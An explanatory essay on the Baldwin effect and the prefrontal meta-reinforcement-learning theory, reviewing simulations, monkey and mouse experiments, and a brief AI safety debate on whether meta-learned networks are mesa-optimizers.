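Archerfish may be a real example of the Baldwin effect. They shoot down insects with jets of water, which the young have to learn by watching others, and their eyes are adapted to seeing airborne insects from under water. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, presume that the eyes changed after the fish had begun shooting, but this order is only an inference. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, found no clear empirical evidence for the effect in nature, and much of the support for it comes from simulations.

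### Hinton and Nowlan's model

The most influential simulation comes from Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They imagined an animal whose brain has 20 possible connections and gains an advantage only if all 20 are set correctly. With two settings each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. An animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection can't favor one animal over another until one gets all 20 right by luck. Hinton and Nowlan compared finding the right combination to looking for a needle in a haystack.

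In the model, one gene controls each connection and comes in three variants, or alleles. Allele 1 fixes the connection correctly, allele 0 fixes it wrongly, and allele ? leaves it to learning. The first generation has 1,000 animals, and each of their genes has a 25 per cent chance of being 1, a 25 per cent chance of being 0 and a 50 per cent chance of being ?. Learning is the crudest kind possible. On each of up to 1,000 trials, the animal sets all its ? connections at random, and it stops if it hits the right combination. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the fitness formula:

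F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

Here i is the number of the trial on which the animal succeeds, or 1,000 if it never does. An animal born with all the right connections has a fitness of 20, one that succeeds on trial 500 has a fitness of 10.5, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Animals with higher fitness are more likely to become parents. Each offspring gets the first part of its gene sequence from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherits nothing that either parent learned.

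The table shows the average fitness that Harvey calculated for animals with no wrong alleles.

| Number of ? alleles (the rest are 1) | Chance of success on each trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.29 |
| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.23 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.39 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No trials needed | 20 |

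Learning lets selection favor animals whose genes hold only part of the solution. An animal with ten correct alleles and ten learnable ones does much better than one with five correct and fifteen learnable. About three of the first 1,000 animals have no wrong alleles and so have some chance of learning the rest of the solution, whereas the chance of an animal having all 20 correct alleles is about one in a trillion. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to the evolutionary search as producing and testing a new animal, and it uses far fewer resources.

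Houghton (2024) reports in *Cooperation as well as learning* that the wrong alleles in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation disappeared within about 20 generations. The learnable alleles (?) levelled off at about 45 per cent of the total, and the correct alleles (1) made up the rest. Hinton and Nowlan explained the survival of the learnable alleles by weak selection. An animal with only a few ? alleles almost always finds the answer within a few trials, so replacing its last ? with a 1 raises its average fitness only from 19.96 to 20.

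Harvey found that chance matters too. The first animal to succeed has up to 20 times the fitness of the others, and within about ten generations half or more of the population's genes typically come from it. Any ? alleles it happened to carry spread along with its correct ones. After that, differences in fitness are so small that genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies, can leave the whole population with ? at a position. Without mutation, allele 1 can never return there. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, the whole population had ? at one or more positions by generation 500. But his populations ended with only 6 to 20 per cent ? alleles, and he could not explain the much higher figure in the original.

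### How general is the result?

The persistence of learnable alleles points to a gap in Hinton and Nowlan's demonstration. In *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, Fontanari and Santos (2017) objected that it showed only the first stage of the Baldwin effect, in which selection favours learning. To test the second stage, they ran the model many times, each time until every animal had the same genes. With learning, all 20 correct alleles took over in 16.7 per cent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated the chance of this happening without learning at about one in ten million.

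In populations of this size, the inborn solution was most likely to take over when each animal had about 250 trials. With 1,000 trials, learning was easy enough that animals that had to learn did nearly as well as those born with the solution, which weakened selection for the correct alleles.

The difference between evolution with and without learning also depends on the starting conditions. Santos and colleagues showed that a combination of all 20 correct alleles can spread without learning. Hinton and Nowlan had thought that mating would break up the combination, so that an animal with all 20 would have fewer than one equally good descendant on average. Without learning, each gene is either 1 or 0, and Santos and colleagues assumed that the two were equally common. An offspring of a perfect parent and a random partner then has a 1 in 19 chance of inheriting the full set, and the perfect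 parent's fitness gives it about 20 matings. The perfect parent therefore has 20/19 ≈ 1.05 perfect offspring on average, which is enough for the combination to spread. In their simulations without learning, it took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

These populations began with half their alleles correct, while the learning populations began with only a quarter correct. Fontanari and Santos found that learning helps enormously when correct alleles are rare at first, but can reduce the chance of success when correct alleles are common and learnable ones are scarce. The model shows that learning can help a very difficult search succeed, but we can't use its figures to estimate how much learning sped up the evolution of real animals.

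Real evolution may seldom involve such a search. If each partial improvement helps an animal a little, selection can accumulate those improvements without learning. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which plasticity sped up evolution when fitness had a sharper peak but slowed it when fitness followed a smooth bell curve. Learning can hide genetic differences, since a poorly equipped animal that learns well may survive as often as a well-equipped one. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that their effect would be of little interest to biologists who think partial improvements usually help in nature.

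Cooperation can also create a slope. Houghton ran a similar model in which animals cooperated in groups of four instead of learning. A group succeeded if, for each of 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of correct genes per animal rose rapidly to 16 and then more slowly towards 20. Having only some of the right genes was useful because other members of the group could supply the missing ones.

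The genomic bottleneck raises a different problem. Hinton and Nowlan's model gives each connection its own gene, which is impossible in a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, so the genome cannot take over, synapse by synapse, what an animal has learned. Hinton and Nowlan anticipated this objection, arguing that a gene could affect the probabilities of many connections at once and that learning would still help the search. Their argument supports the first stage of the effect, in which learning guides evolution, better than the second, in which genes replace learning. A gene may make a whole type of skill easier to learn, but it's harder to see how a few genes could specify one particular memory in the cortex.

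Morgan and colleagues asked which learned abilities are most likely to become inborn. In their simulations, selection acted most strongly on abilities that were important for survival, hard to learn, or necessary for other abilities. If this holds for real brains, selection should tend to make the foundations of learning inborn and leave easily learned details to experience.

### Inherited goals

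Hinton and Nowlan's animals stop guessing when they hit on the right combination, so they need some way of recognising success. Hinton and Nowlan noted in passing that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. Recognising success is harder for real animals, because they cannot observe their own fitness. *Learning and evolution* explains that an animal's senses provide a great deal of information during its life, but only very indirect evidence of how well it is doing. Evolution may solve this problem by turning some of that information into an internal reward signal.

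In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated the evolution of creatures that could learn. The creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two neural networks. An evaluation network, fixed for life, converted what the creature sensed into a number for how good its situation was. An action network chose the creature's moves and changed with experience. If the evaluation rose after a move, the creature became more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. The researchers didn't specify what the creatures should value, but creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, so sensible evaluations tended to spread.

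Populations with both evolution and learning did better than populations with either alone. In one long run, selection first acted mainly on the genes for valuing food and later on the genes for approaching it directly. This fits the Baldwin effect, since later creatures approached food from birth, which their ancestors had needed to learn to do.

An inherited reward signal need not match fitness. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed why in a 2009 paper on where rewards come from. They placed a learner in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its fitness was the number of time steps it spent not hungry. They measured the fitness of learners using many different reward functions. The best function penalised thirst as well as hunger, although thirst didn't directly affect fitness. A learner rewarded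 only for eating had to discover that drinking made eating possible, which used up part of its limited life.

In a second experiment, the boxes contained food only in the second half of the learner's life. The best reward function rewarded the learner for opening boxes from the beginning, so it already had the skill when food appeared. Someone watching only the first half might think it was playing.

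Singh, Lewis and Barto searched the reward functions directly rather than simulating natural selection, but selection could favour such rewards for the same reason. Turney similarly argues that no animal could work out how each action would affect its number of descendants, so animals have simpler goals, such as eating sweet, fatty food. How well these goals serve fitness depends on the environment. A taste for sugar is useful where sugar is scarce but can cause harm where it is plentiful.

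This bears on whose goals an animal's behaviour serves. The learning rule uses the reward signal the animal inherited, not the reproductive success that led selection to keep that signal. If getting the reward no longer helps the animal reproduce, learning still makes the animal better at getting it.

### Evolving networks that learn faster

Selection also acts on how quickly an animal learns. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* models a childhood in which each failure at a task might be fatal. The chance of reaching adulthood is the product of the chances of surviving each stage. Suppose one animal's chances of surviving three successive stages are 0.9, 0.99 and 0.99, and another's are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99. They finish equally skilled, but the first has an 88 per cent chance of growing up and the second only 80 per cent. In this model, natural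 selection acts as the outer loop of meta-learning, favouring starting connections and learning rules that lead to good performance throughout childhood, not just at the end.

In 2026 neuroscientists simulated such an outer loop with a method called evolutionary conditioning. Each network started with inherited connection strengths and trained briefly on a task. Its performance after training determined its chance of becoming a parent. Its offspring inherited the strengths it had before training, with small random changes. Some earlier simulations had passed on the trained strengths, which amounts to Lamarckian inheritance.

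One task was to learn the attributes of various plants and animals, for example that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, untrained networks still did no better than at the start. But when the researchers trained them, they reached a set standard after about 148 passes through the material, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Selection had made the networks learn faster without giving them the knowledge, whereas in Hinton and Nowlan's model correct settings gradually became inborn.

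A second task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. Here too the evolved networks performed no better than random ones before training, dropping the pole after about five of a possible 1,000 time steps. But they chose left or right as fully trained networks did more often than chance, so they had inherited something relevant to the task that did not show in their scores.

The tenfold gain in speed is strong evidence that selection can prepare a network to learn, but only for this kind of task. The test used the same facts that the networks' ancestors had trained on, so the result doesn't show that the networks would learn other things faster. Only the starting connections evolved, not the learning rule, although other researchers have evolved learning rules. Selection also acted on each connection strength separately, which the genomic bottleneck rules out for a large brain.

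The preparation also took far more training than it saved any one network. With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes through the material for each, 4,000 generations required 40 million passes, while the saving in a single network's training was about 1,450. This is worthwhile only if many later learners share the benefit, as the descendants of a successful animal do.

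## How could dopamine train the prefrontal cortex to become a second learner?

In evolutionary simulations, selection is the outer loop, and it takes thousands of generations to produce networks that learn quickly. The prefrontal theory adds an outer loop that dopamine drives within a single lifetime. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick proposed it in 2018 with five colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*.

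### The puzzle

Two sets of findings fitted badly with the standard dopamine account, in which animals learn from reward through changes in their synapses.

The first came from recordings in the prefrontal cortex. Some neurons there carry information about the expected value of actions and objects, and about the animal's recent choices and rewards. Their activity changes from trial to trial much as the values in a reinforcement learning algorithm do. The brain therefore seemed to contain two complete systems for learning from reward, one based on changing synapses and the other on changing activity, and it wasn't clear why it would need both.

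Some researchers suggested that dopamine supports model-free learning, which records how well each action has turned out, while the prefrontal cortex supports model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how a task works, such as which action leads where. But the second set of findings showed that dopamine signals also reflect a task's structure. If only one of two options gives rewards at a time, and a monkey finds that one option has stopped giving them, its dopamine neurons respond more strongly to the other option before the monkey has tried it again.

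### Three premises

Wang and colleagues start from three assumptions, each of which other researchers had already made.

1. **A recurrent network.** The prefrontal cortex forms a network with the parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus that connect to it (the thalamus is a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex). The network is recurrent, meaning that its activity feeds back into it, so it can hold information from one moment to the next. It receives what the animal perceives, along with its last action and reward, and it produces actions and estimates of value.
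2. **Dopamine-driven weight changes.** Reward prediction errors gradually adjust the strengths of the network's connections, which modellers call weights. This learning is model-free.
3. **A series of related tasks.** The animal keeps meeting new problems that share some structure.

Suppose an animal gets ten tries a day at finding food behind one of two doors. Each morning the food is placed behind a door chosen at random, where it stays all day. An animal that always opens the left door finds food five times a day on average. Its synapses change too slowly for it to form a new habit each morning. But if its brain activity preserves the result of the first try and affects the next choice, the animal can find the food on every later try, for an average of 9.5 times a day. Connections that make this happen bring more reward, so dopamine tends to strengthen them.

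All three premises matter. Without recurrence, nothing would preserve the first result. If the food were always behind the left door, a fixed habit would be enough. Without dopamine-driven learning, nothing would shape the network's activity into a useful record. Together, they allow the slow learning rule to produce a network that learns quickly by a different procedure.

### The two-armed bandit

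The simplest demonstration uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines ("arms") that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an artificial network on thousands of these problems.

1. **Task.** At the start of each episode, a program draws a payout probability for each arm at random. These probabilities stay the same for 100 trials. Each choice pays either 1 or 0.
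2. **Inputs.** On each trial the network receives its last action, the reward that followed, and the trial number.
3. **Recurrent state.** A layer of 48 units combines these inputs with its own activity from the previous trial. The units are of a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). They keep their contents by default, and adjustable gates control what they take in, keep and pass on.
4. **Outputs.** The network gives a probability for choosing each arm, from which the program draws the next action. It also gives an estimate of the reward still to come.
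5. **Training.** Over 20,000 episodes, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses prediction errors to adjust the weights. The network's activity resets at the start of each episode, so only the weights carry anything over from one bandit to the next.
6. **Test.** The researchers set the learning rate to zero, which freezes the weights, and run 300 new episodes.

The network kept learning with its weights frozen. In each new episode it tried both arms and gradually settled on the better one. Its regret, the expected reward it lost by choosing the worse arm, was lower than that of two standard algorithms designed for bandits, though higher than that of the best possible method. These results are averages over the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they don't show how well such a network usually does. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, it did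 no better than chance.

Since the weights could not change, the network must have learned through changes in its activity. Large language models do something similar when they adapt to examples in their input.

### How activity can carry a running estimate

A circuit simple enough to build by hand shows how this is possible. Give each arm one unit whose activity stands for the arm's estimated payout. After each choice, the chosen arm's unit updates as follows, while a closed gate keeps the other unit's activity unchanged:

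new activity = 0.5 × old activity + 0.5 × reward

The two 0.5s are fixed weights, one on the unit's connection to itself and the other on its reward input. The formula is equivalent to

new activity = old activity + 0.5 × (reward − old activity)

This update has the same form as the rule V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, with α = 0.5 and no later reward to consider. In the standard dopamine account, the update changes a synapse, but here it changes only the activity of a unit. Suppose both units start at 0.5, and the circuit tries the left arm first, then chooses the arm whose unit is more active.

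| Trial | Choice | Reward | Left unit afterwards | Right unit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.438 |
| 5 | Right | 1 | 0.25 | 0.719 |

The circuit has learned to prefer the right arm and still chooses it after one failure, without any change in its weights. A trained network spreads this information over many units and can update it in more complicated ways.

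### Learning procedures that fit their tasks

The procedure a network learns depends on the problems it was trained on. In one version of the 2016 experiment, the two payout probabilities always added to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence in favour of the other. Networks trained on these bandits used this regularity and did better on them than networks trained on unrelated arms, but did worse when the arms were unrelated.

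Another experiment had eleven arms and five trials per episode. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1, and the position of the best arm changed between episodes. The eleventh arm paid one tenth of the best arm's number, so a payout of 0.3 meant that arm 3 was best. On the first trial, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others paid 1.4. But choosing the eleventh arm first and the best arm on the other four trials gives an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until the best turns up. The trained network used the eleventh arm this way, so slow reward-driven training had produced a policy that gave up immediate reward for useful information.

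The two loops can also learn at very different speeds. In a simulation with changing payouts, Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights with a learning rate of 0.00005, while the trained network's own effective learning rate was thousands of times higher.

### Probability matching and inferred value

The 2018 paper applies the same kind of network to six sets of findings about animals and people. One concerns monkeys that chose between two targets by looking at them. In the simulated version, a target became more likely to pay the longer the network left it alone:

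p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

Here p₀ is the target's basic probability of giving a reward and n is the number of trials since the network last chose it. Suppose the basic probability is 0.4 for the first target and 0.1 for the second. After the network has passed over the second target four times in a row, that target's chance of giving a reward is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, slightly better than the first target's 0.4. The network therefore earns more reward if it tries the second target occasionally.

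Monkeys in such tasks divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target has given them, a pattern called probability matching. The trained network did the same with its weights frozen, even for base reward probabilities the researchers left out of its training. Like neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, some of its units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice.

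Another simulation dealt with dopamine signals that reflect inferred value. A monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side earned juice, and the rewarded side occasionally switched without warning. Suppose the left side has been rewarded, so that V(left) = 1 and V(right) = 0. The monkey then looks left and gets nothing. A simple model-free learner with α = 0.5 would lower V(left) to 0.5 but leave V(right) at 0, because nothing has happened on the right. But the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to the next target on the right as if it were valuable.

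The network reproduced this effect because its own value estimates supply the V in δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Its activity tracked which side was currently rewarded, so a single missing reward on the left changed its estimates for both sides. On this account, dopamine signals reflect the structure of a task because the prefrontal cortex, which dopamine trained, supplies the predictions used to compute them. The network did not fully match the monkeys, whose dopamine neurons responded less to inferred changes in value than to experienced ones. It did not show this difference.

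### The two-step task

Researchers often use the two-step task to distinguish model-based from model-free learning. In the version that Wang and colleagues simulated, each trial begins with a choice between actions A and B. Action A leads to state X on 80 per cent of trials and to state Y on the other 20 per cent, and these probabilities are reversed for B. One state gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. At the start of each trial, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the states swap reward probabilities.

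Suppose an animal chooses A, happens to land in Y, and gets a reward. A model-free learner repeats A because A led to reward. A model-based learner switches to B, because Y now looks like the good state and B is the usual way to reach it. If Y does give a reward 90 per cent of the time, B will lead to a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for A.

| What happened after the first choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
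|---|---|---|
| Usual state, reward | Repeats the choice | Repeats the choice |
| Usual state, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare state, reward | Repeats the choice | Switches |
| Rare state, no reward | Switches | Repeats the choice |

These are only tendencies. Choices after a rare state distinguish the two kinds of learner, and people and rats usually show at least part of the model-based pattern.

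Wang and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The network then showed the model-based pattern with its weights frozen. Its prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89 in the one network they analysed) and had almost no separate relation to those of a model-free one. The network was more purely model-based than people in an earlier brain-imaging study, who showed a mixture of model-based and model-free patterns.

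The network could have produced this pattern without planning ahead, by learning a direct response to certain histories, such as "after A, then Y, then a reward, choose B", rather than comparing the likely results of A and B. In the 2016 paper, Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in a suitable way, and they suspected that their network worked like this. In 2018 they also examined how the previous five trials affected each choice, and argued that the results ruled out one alternative model-free explanation. The behaviour shows that the network used the task's structure, whether or not it planned ahead.

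### Harlow's task

Wang and colleagues simulated Harlow's experiment using photographs on a virtual screen instead of objects. The network received the raw image, 84 by 84 pixels, and had to turn its view first to a cross in the centre and then to one of two pictures. Choosing one picture earned 1 point and choosing the other lost 1. After six trials with the same pair, a new pair appeared. In the final test, the network's weights were frozen and all the pictures came from a set it had never seen.

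Successful networks guessed on the first trial and were almost always right from the second trial on, like Harlow's monkeys after long practice. In a control version, the wrong picture changed on every trial, and networks trained on it did equally well.

But only 14 of the 50 networks reached top performance, and the published learning curves show the average of those 14. Even these needed far more practice than Harlow's monkeys. Once they were doing better than chance, they took a median of 4,875 more episodes to reach top performance. Each episode used one pair of pictures, and Harlow gave his monkeys only 344 such problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because evolution and earlier experience have already prepared a monkey's brain. Still, the simulation does more to explain how an animal could solve a new problem in one trial than how it acquired this ability so quickly.

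### A second role for dopamine

The theory also suggests a new interpretation of optogenetic experiments, in which researchers use light to switch dopamine neurons on or off. When this changes an animal's choices, the standard explanation is that a false prediction error has changed its synapses. But if the prefrontal network also receives the dopamine signal as an input, a false signal could change the animal's choices by changing the network's activity.

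Wang and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment in which rats chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and a risky lever that sometimes gave a large one. Blocking dopamine when the risky lever gave a reward made the rats choose it less often, and triggering dopamine when it gave none made them choose it more.

In the simulation, the safe lever always gave a reward of 1, and the risky lever gave a reward of 4 with a probability of either 0.125 or 0.5. The network had to learn whether the risky lever's average reward was 0.5 or 2. It received the reward prediction error as an input instead of the reward. The researchers imitated blocked dopamine by subtracting 4 from this input whenever the risky lever gave a reward, and triggered dopamine by adding 1 whenever it gave none. The network's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats', even though its weights were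 frozen.

Dopamine could therefore both change synapses slowly and quickly signal recent events to the prefrontal network. Either effect could explain the rats' choices, so finding that dopamine manipulations change behaviour doesn't by itself show that they do so by changing synapses.

### Predictions and simplifications

Two of the theory's predictions concern interventions in the brain. If dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to use the structure of tasks, disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal is first learning a task like the two-step task should interfere with the development of model-based behaviour. If the prefrontal cortex supplies the predictions behind dopamine signals, damaging or silencing it, or connected parts of the striatum, should stop task structure from influencing those signals. Wang and colleagues also suggest comparing activity in their trained networks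 with recordings from animals doing the same tasks.

The model leaves out much anatomical detail. Most simulations treat the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network, although its regions differ in their cells, connections and probable functions. Similar loops connect other parts of the cortex with the basal ganglia, and Wang and colleagues cannot rule out that meta-learning happens there too. They think it is more likely in the prefrontal loop, which receives information about recent actions and rewards and can hold it long enough.

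The training algorithm, backpropagation through time, is a more serious simplification. It works backwards through up to 300 time steps to calculate how each weight should change. A dopamine signal that broadcasts a single number to many synapses doesn't contain a separate correction for each one, and the simulations don't show how the brain could produce these corrections.

An animal's synapses also keep changing while it solves a problem, unlike the frozen weights in these networks. The frozen networks show that activity alone can support fast learning, but experiments on animals are needed to find out whether they rely on it. This is especially so because Wang and colleagues looked for broad similarities to existing data and did not fit their model to it closely.

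### Is the second algorithm a surprise?

In episode #106 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Botvinick described starting with one learning algorithm and seeing another emerge spontaneously. A written summary of the interview circulated among AI safety researchers in 2020. Its author took the result as tentative evidence that training readily produces mesa-optimizers, systems that search for ways to meet their own objectives.

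The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that anyone familiar with reinforcement learning should have expected the result. A bandit is a problem of partial observation, because the player cannot see which arm is better and has to work it out from past rewards. Any good policy must therefore depend on the history of actions and rewards, and reinforcement learning, when it works, tends to find good policies. So a network that does well on new bandits will change its choices in response to that history, and we can call this learning if we like.

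Shah accepted that the network learned through changes in its activity, but denied that this should make anyone more confident that trained networks contain internal searches. A network might compare possible actions and pick the one that best serves some objective, or it might have acquired a good response to each kind of history. Both would produce the same choices, so we cannot tell which it does from its behaviour on the training tasks. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", agreed that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of such networks.

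Another participant in the discussion distinguished learning a new task from identifying a familiar one. A network trained on bandits can already play every bandit of that type and only has to identify which one it has been given. A system that acquired abilities its training had not prepared would be doing more than this, and might be harder to keep safe. There is no sharp line between the two cases, but the bandit network is clearly closer to identifying a familiar task.

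The summary's author replied that if the prefrontal cortex searches through possible actions, and dopamine trains it to do so, then the brain is an example of a learning process that produced a searcher. That would be important evidence about mesa-optimizers, but the simulations do not test either claim about the brain.

### The Bayesian reply

Other contributors argued that the networks do more than follow a simple rule such as repeating whatever was last rewarded. They cited *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which showed mathematically that this kind of training pushes a network towards Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for each possible state of the world and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives.

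For example, suppose a network has to predict coin tosses, and each training sequence uses one of two equally common coins. One lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent.

1. Take 2,000 training sequences, 1,000 from each coin. About 900 of the first coin's sequences begin with heads, but only about 100 of the second coin's do.
2. Among these 1,000 sequences, the next toss is heads about 900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 820 times.
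3. A network that has learned to predict well after one head will therefore give heads a probability of about 0.82.
4. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability of having the first coin is 0.9, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Nobody tells the network about the two coins or about Bayes' rule. The training data contain the right proportions already, because a coin that favours heads produces more of the sequences that begin with heads. In general, the predictor with the lowest average error is

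P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

where θ stands for a possible source of the data, such as one of the coins, and the sum runs over all of them. A network that comes close to this formula has in effect done the calculation in advance, during training, and needs no change in its weights to use it.

To predict this way, the network must keep a summary of the past in its activity. If all biases of a coin are equally likely at the start, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This is 2/4 whether heads came before tails or tails before heads, so a predictor needs to remember only the two counts. When Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 units on coin tosses, its activity patterns formed a grid much like the one these counts would form.

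Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the idea on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal Bayesian solutions are known. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like those solutions. The researchers also trained a separate program to translate each network's internal states into those of the Bayesian solution. The translated states led to nearly the same outputs, so the networks carried the information that the Bayesian solution uses.

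Translating in the opposite direction worked less well. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retained unnecessary details, such as the order of the tosses. The match in outputs is stronger evidence than the similarity between internal states, since even some untrained networks scored well on the similarity measure. They probably did so because every history leaves a distinct trace in their activity. All the tasks were simple, and it is unclear what networks do when the ideal solution is too complicated for them to learn.

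Ortega and colleagues use "spontaneous" for a different case, in which a system learns from one long stream of data instead of separate tasks. A system with limited memory will eventually return to an earlier internal state, and the data between one return and the next can act like a separate task. Meta-learning can then happen even though nobody set up a series of tasks. They warn that designers can't easily control what such a system learns to learn, which makes Botvinick's word "emerge" more apt here than in the bandit experiments.

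### What the dispute establishes about goals

Shah's argument shows that fast learning within a task is not by itself evidence of a goal. It doesn't show, and he didn't claim, that the networks lack goals. The Bayesian results show that trained networks can keep an orderly summary of their evidence, which goes beyond a simple habit. But a coin predictor also keeps such a summary, and there is nothing it could be trying to bring about.

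A bandit player chooses actions, and its training favoured the choices that brought more reward, but even perfect play requires no search at the time of choosing. For many bandits, someone can calculate in advance a number called a Gittins index for each possible record of wins and losses on an arm. The player then only has to look up the numbers for both arms and choose the arm with the higher one. A network could store something like a table of these numbers in its weights, and it would behave the same as a network that weighed up the future on every trial.

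The simulation of the rats' levers tests more directly what the fast learning serves. During training, the error signal and the reward went together, so we could have described the network's choices as serving either. When the researchers altered the signal, the network came to favour the risky lever more, although that lever gave no more reward than before. Its fast learning followed the signal rather than the reward. The part of the network that chose the actions received no other information about reward, so we need not suppose that it wanted the signal. A rat, unlike the network, can also taste its food, and might notice that something was wrong.

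## What do experiments on animals show about this second learner?

Wang and colleagues could freeze a trained network's weights. Neuroscientists can't do this to a whole living brain, but they can block much of the lasting strengthening of synapses in one small area while an animal performs a task. If the prefrontal theory is right, the block should slow the improvement that comes with days of practice, but a well-practised animal should still adjust its choices from trial to trial. Silencing the area's activity should disrupt those adjustments even in a practised animal.

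### Blocking plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, tested these predictions in mice. They chose the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, because its neurons carry information about value and it is connected in both directions with a midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons.

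In one task, a thirsty mouse chooses between two spouts by licking the left or the right. Before each choice, a computer may load a drop of water onto either spout, with a probability of 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. A loaded drop stays there until the mouse collects it. Every 60 to 80 trials, the better side switches without warning. At first, the mice's choices depended little on their recent rewards. Across training sessions, they slowly learned to adapt faster within each session, by favouring whichever side had given water more often in the last few trials.

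To block plasticity, Hattori and colleagues gave neurons in the area a protein that, under blue light, inhibits CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for lasting strengthening. This stops new strengthening but leaves already strengthened synapses as they are. Five mice with the protein received the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 training sessions. Five littermates received the same light but had only a harmless fluorescent protein, and the person training the mice did not know which mice were in which group.

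The groups did equally well for the first five days. After that, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often and made less use of past rewards than the others. They still improved, but more slowly, so Hattori and colleagues conclude only that plasticity in this area is necessary for efficient learning across sessions.

Another five mice trained without the block until their strategy was stable. The researchers then turned on the light every other day for 20 days. The light made no detectable difference to how well these mice did or how they used past rewards.

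In a third experiment, the researchers silenced the area in six trained mice by activating its inhibitory neurons. They did this on about 13 per cent of trials, from just after one choice until the next. On these trials, past rewards had almost no influence on what the mice chose. Each mouse instead fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days, so its choices were not random.

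### Mice and networks on the same task

Hattori and colleagues also trained five artificial networks on the task. Each had 100 simple recurrent units instead of the LSTM units that Wang and colleagues used, and its weights changed only at the end of each 500-trial session.

| | Mice | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of recent rewards on choices | Grew with training | Grew with training |
| Tendency to switch sides regardless of reward | Did not develop | Developed |
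| Neural signal for the value of the last choice | Grew stronger | Grew stronger |
| Neural signal for the difference in value between the sides | Did not grow measurably stronger | Grew stronger |
| Effect of silencing | Less use of past rewards, more side bias | Less use of past rewards, more side bias |

Switching sides is useful because, as in the probability-matching task, an option becomes more likely to yield a reward the longer it goes unchosen. When the reward probabilities are 0.6 and 0.1, the poorer side becomes the better choice after the mouse has passed it over eight times in a row. When they are 0.525 and 0.175, three times is enough. The networks learned to exploit this and the mice did not, so training had given the networks and the mice different fast learning procedures for the same task.

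The experiments give causal evidence that plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex speeds up the slow learning, and that activity there is necessary for using past rewards. They do not show that a mouse stores its running estimate of each side's value in this activity. Silencing the area between two choices should have erased the estimate if it were stored only there, but the mice largely regained their use of past rewards on the following trials. Other parts of the brain must therefore have preserved or restored the information. Hattori and colleagues also expect other areas to help maintain and update values.

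The lack of effect in trained mice is also limited evidence, because the protein blocks only plasticity that depends on CaMKII, and only in one area. Brief changes in how much a synapse transmits, or lasting changes in other areas, could still have contributed.

One control measurement is also puzzling. After 30 sessions with the light, neurons in a mouse with the blocking protein carried value signals about as well as those in a control mouse. The researchers took this to show that the treatment had not damaged the cells. But if plasticity builds these signals, one might expect the block to weaken them. The comparison can't settle whether plasticity builds them, because it involved only one mouse of each kind and the treated mice did eventually learn something.

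### Transfer to new problems
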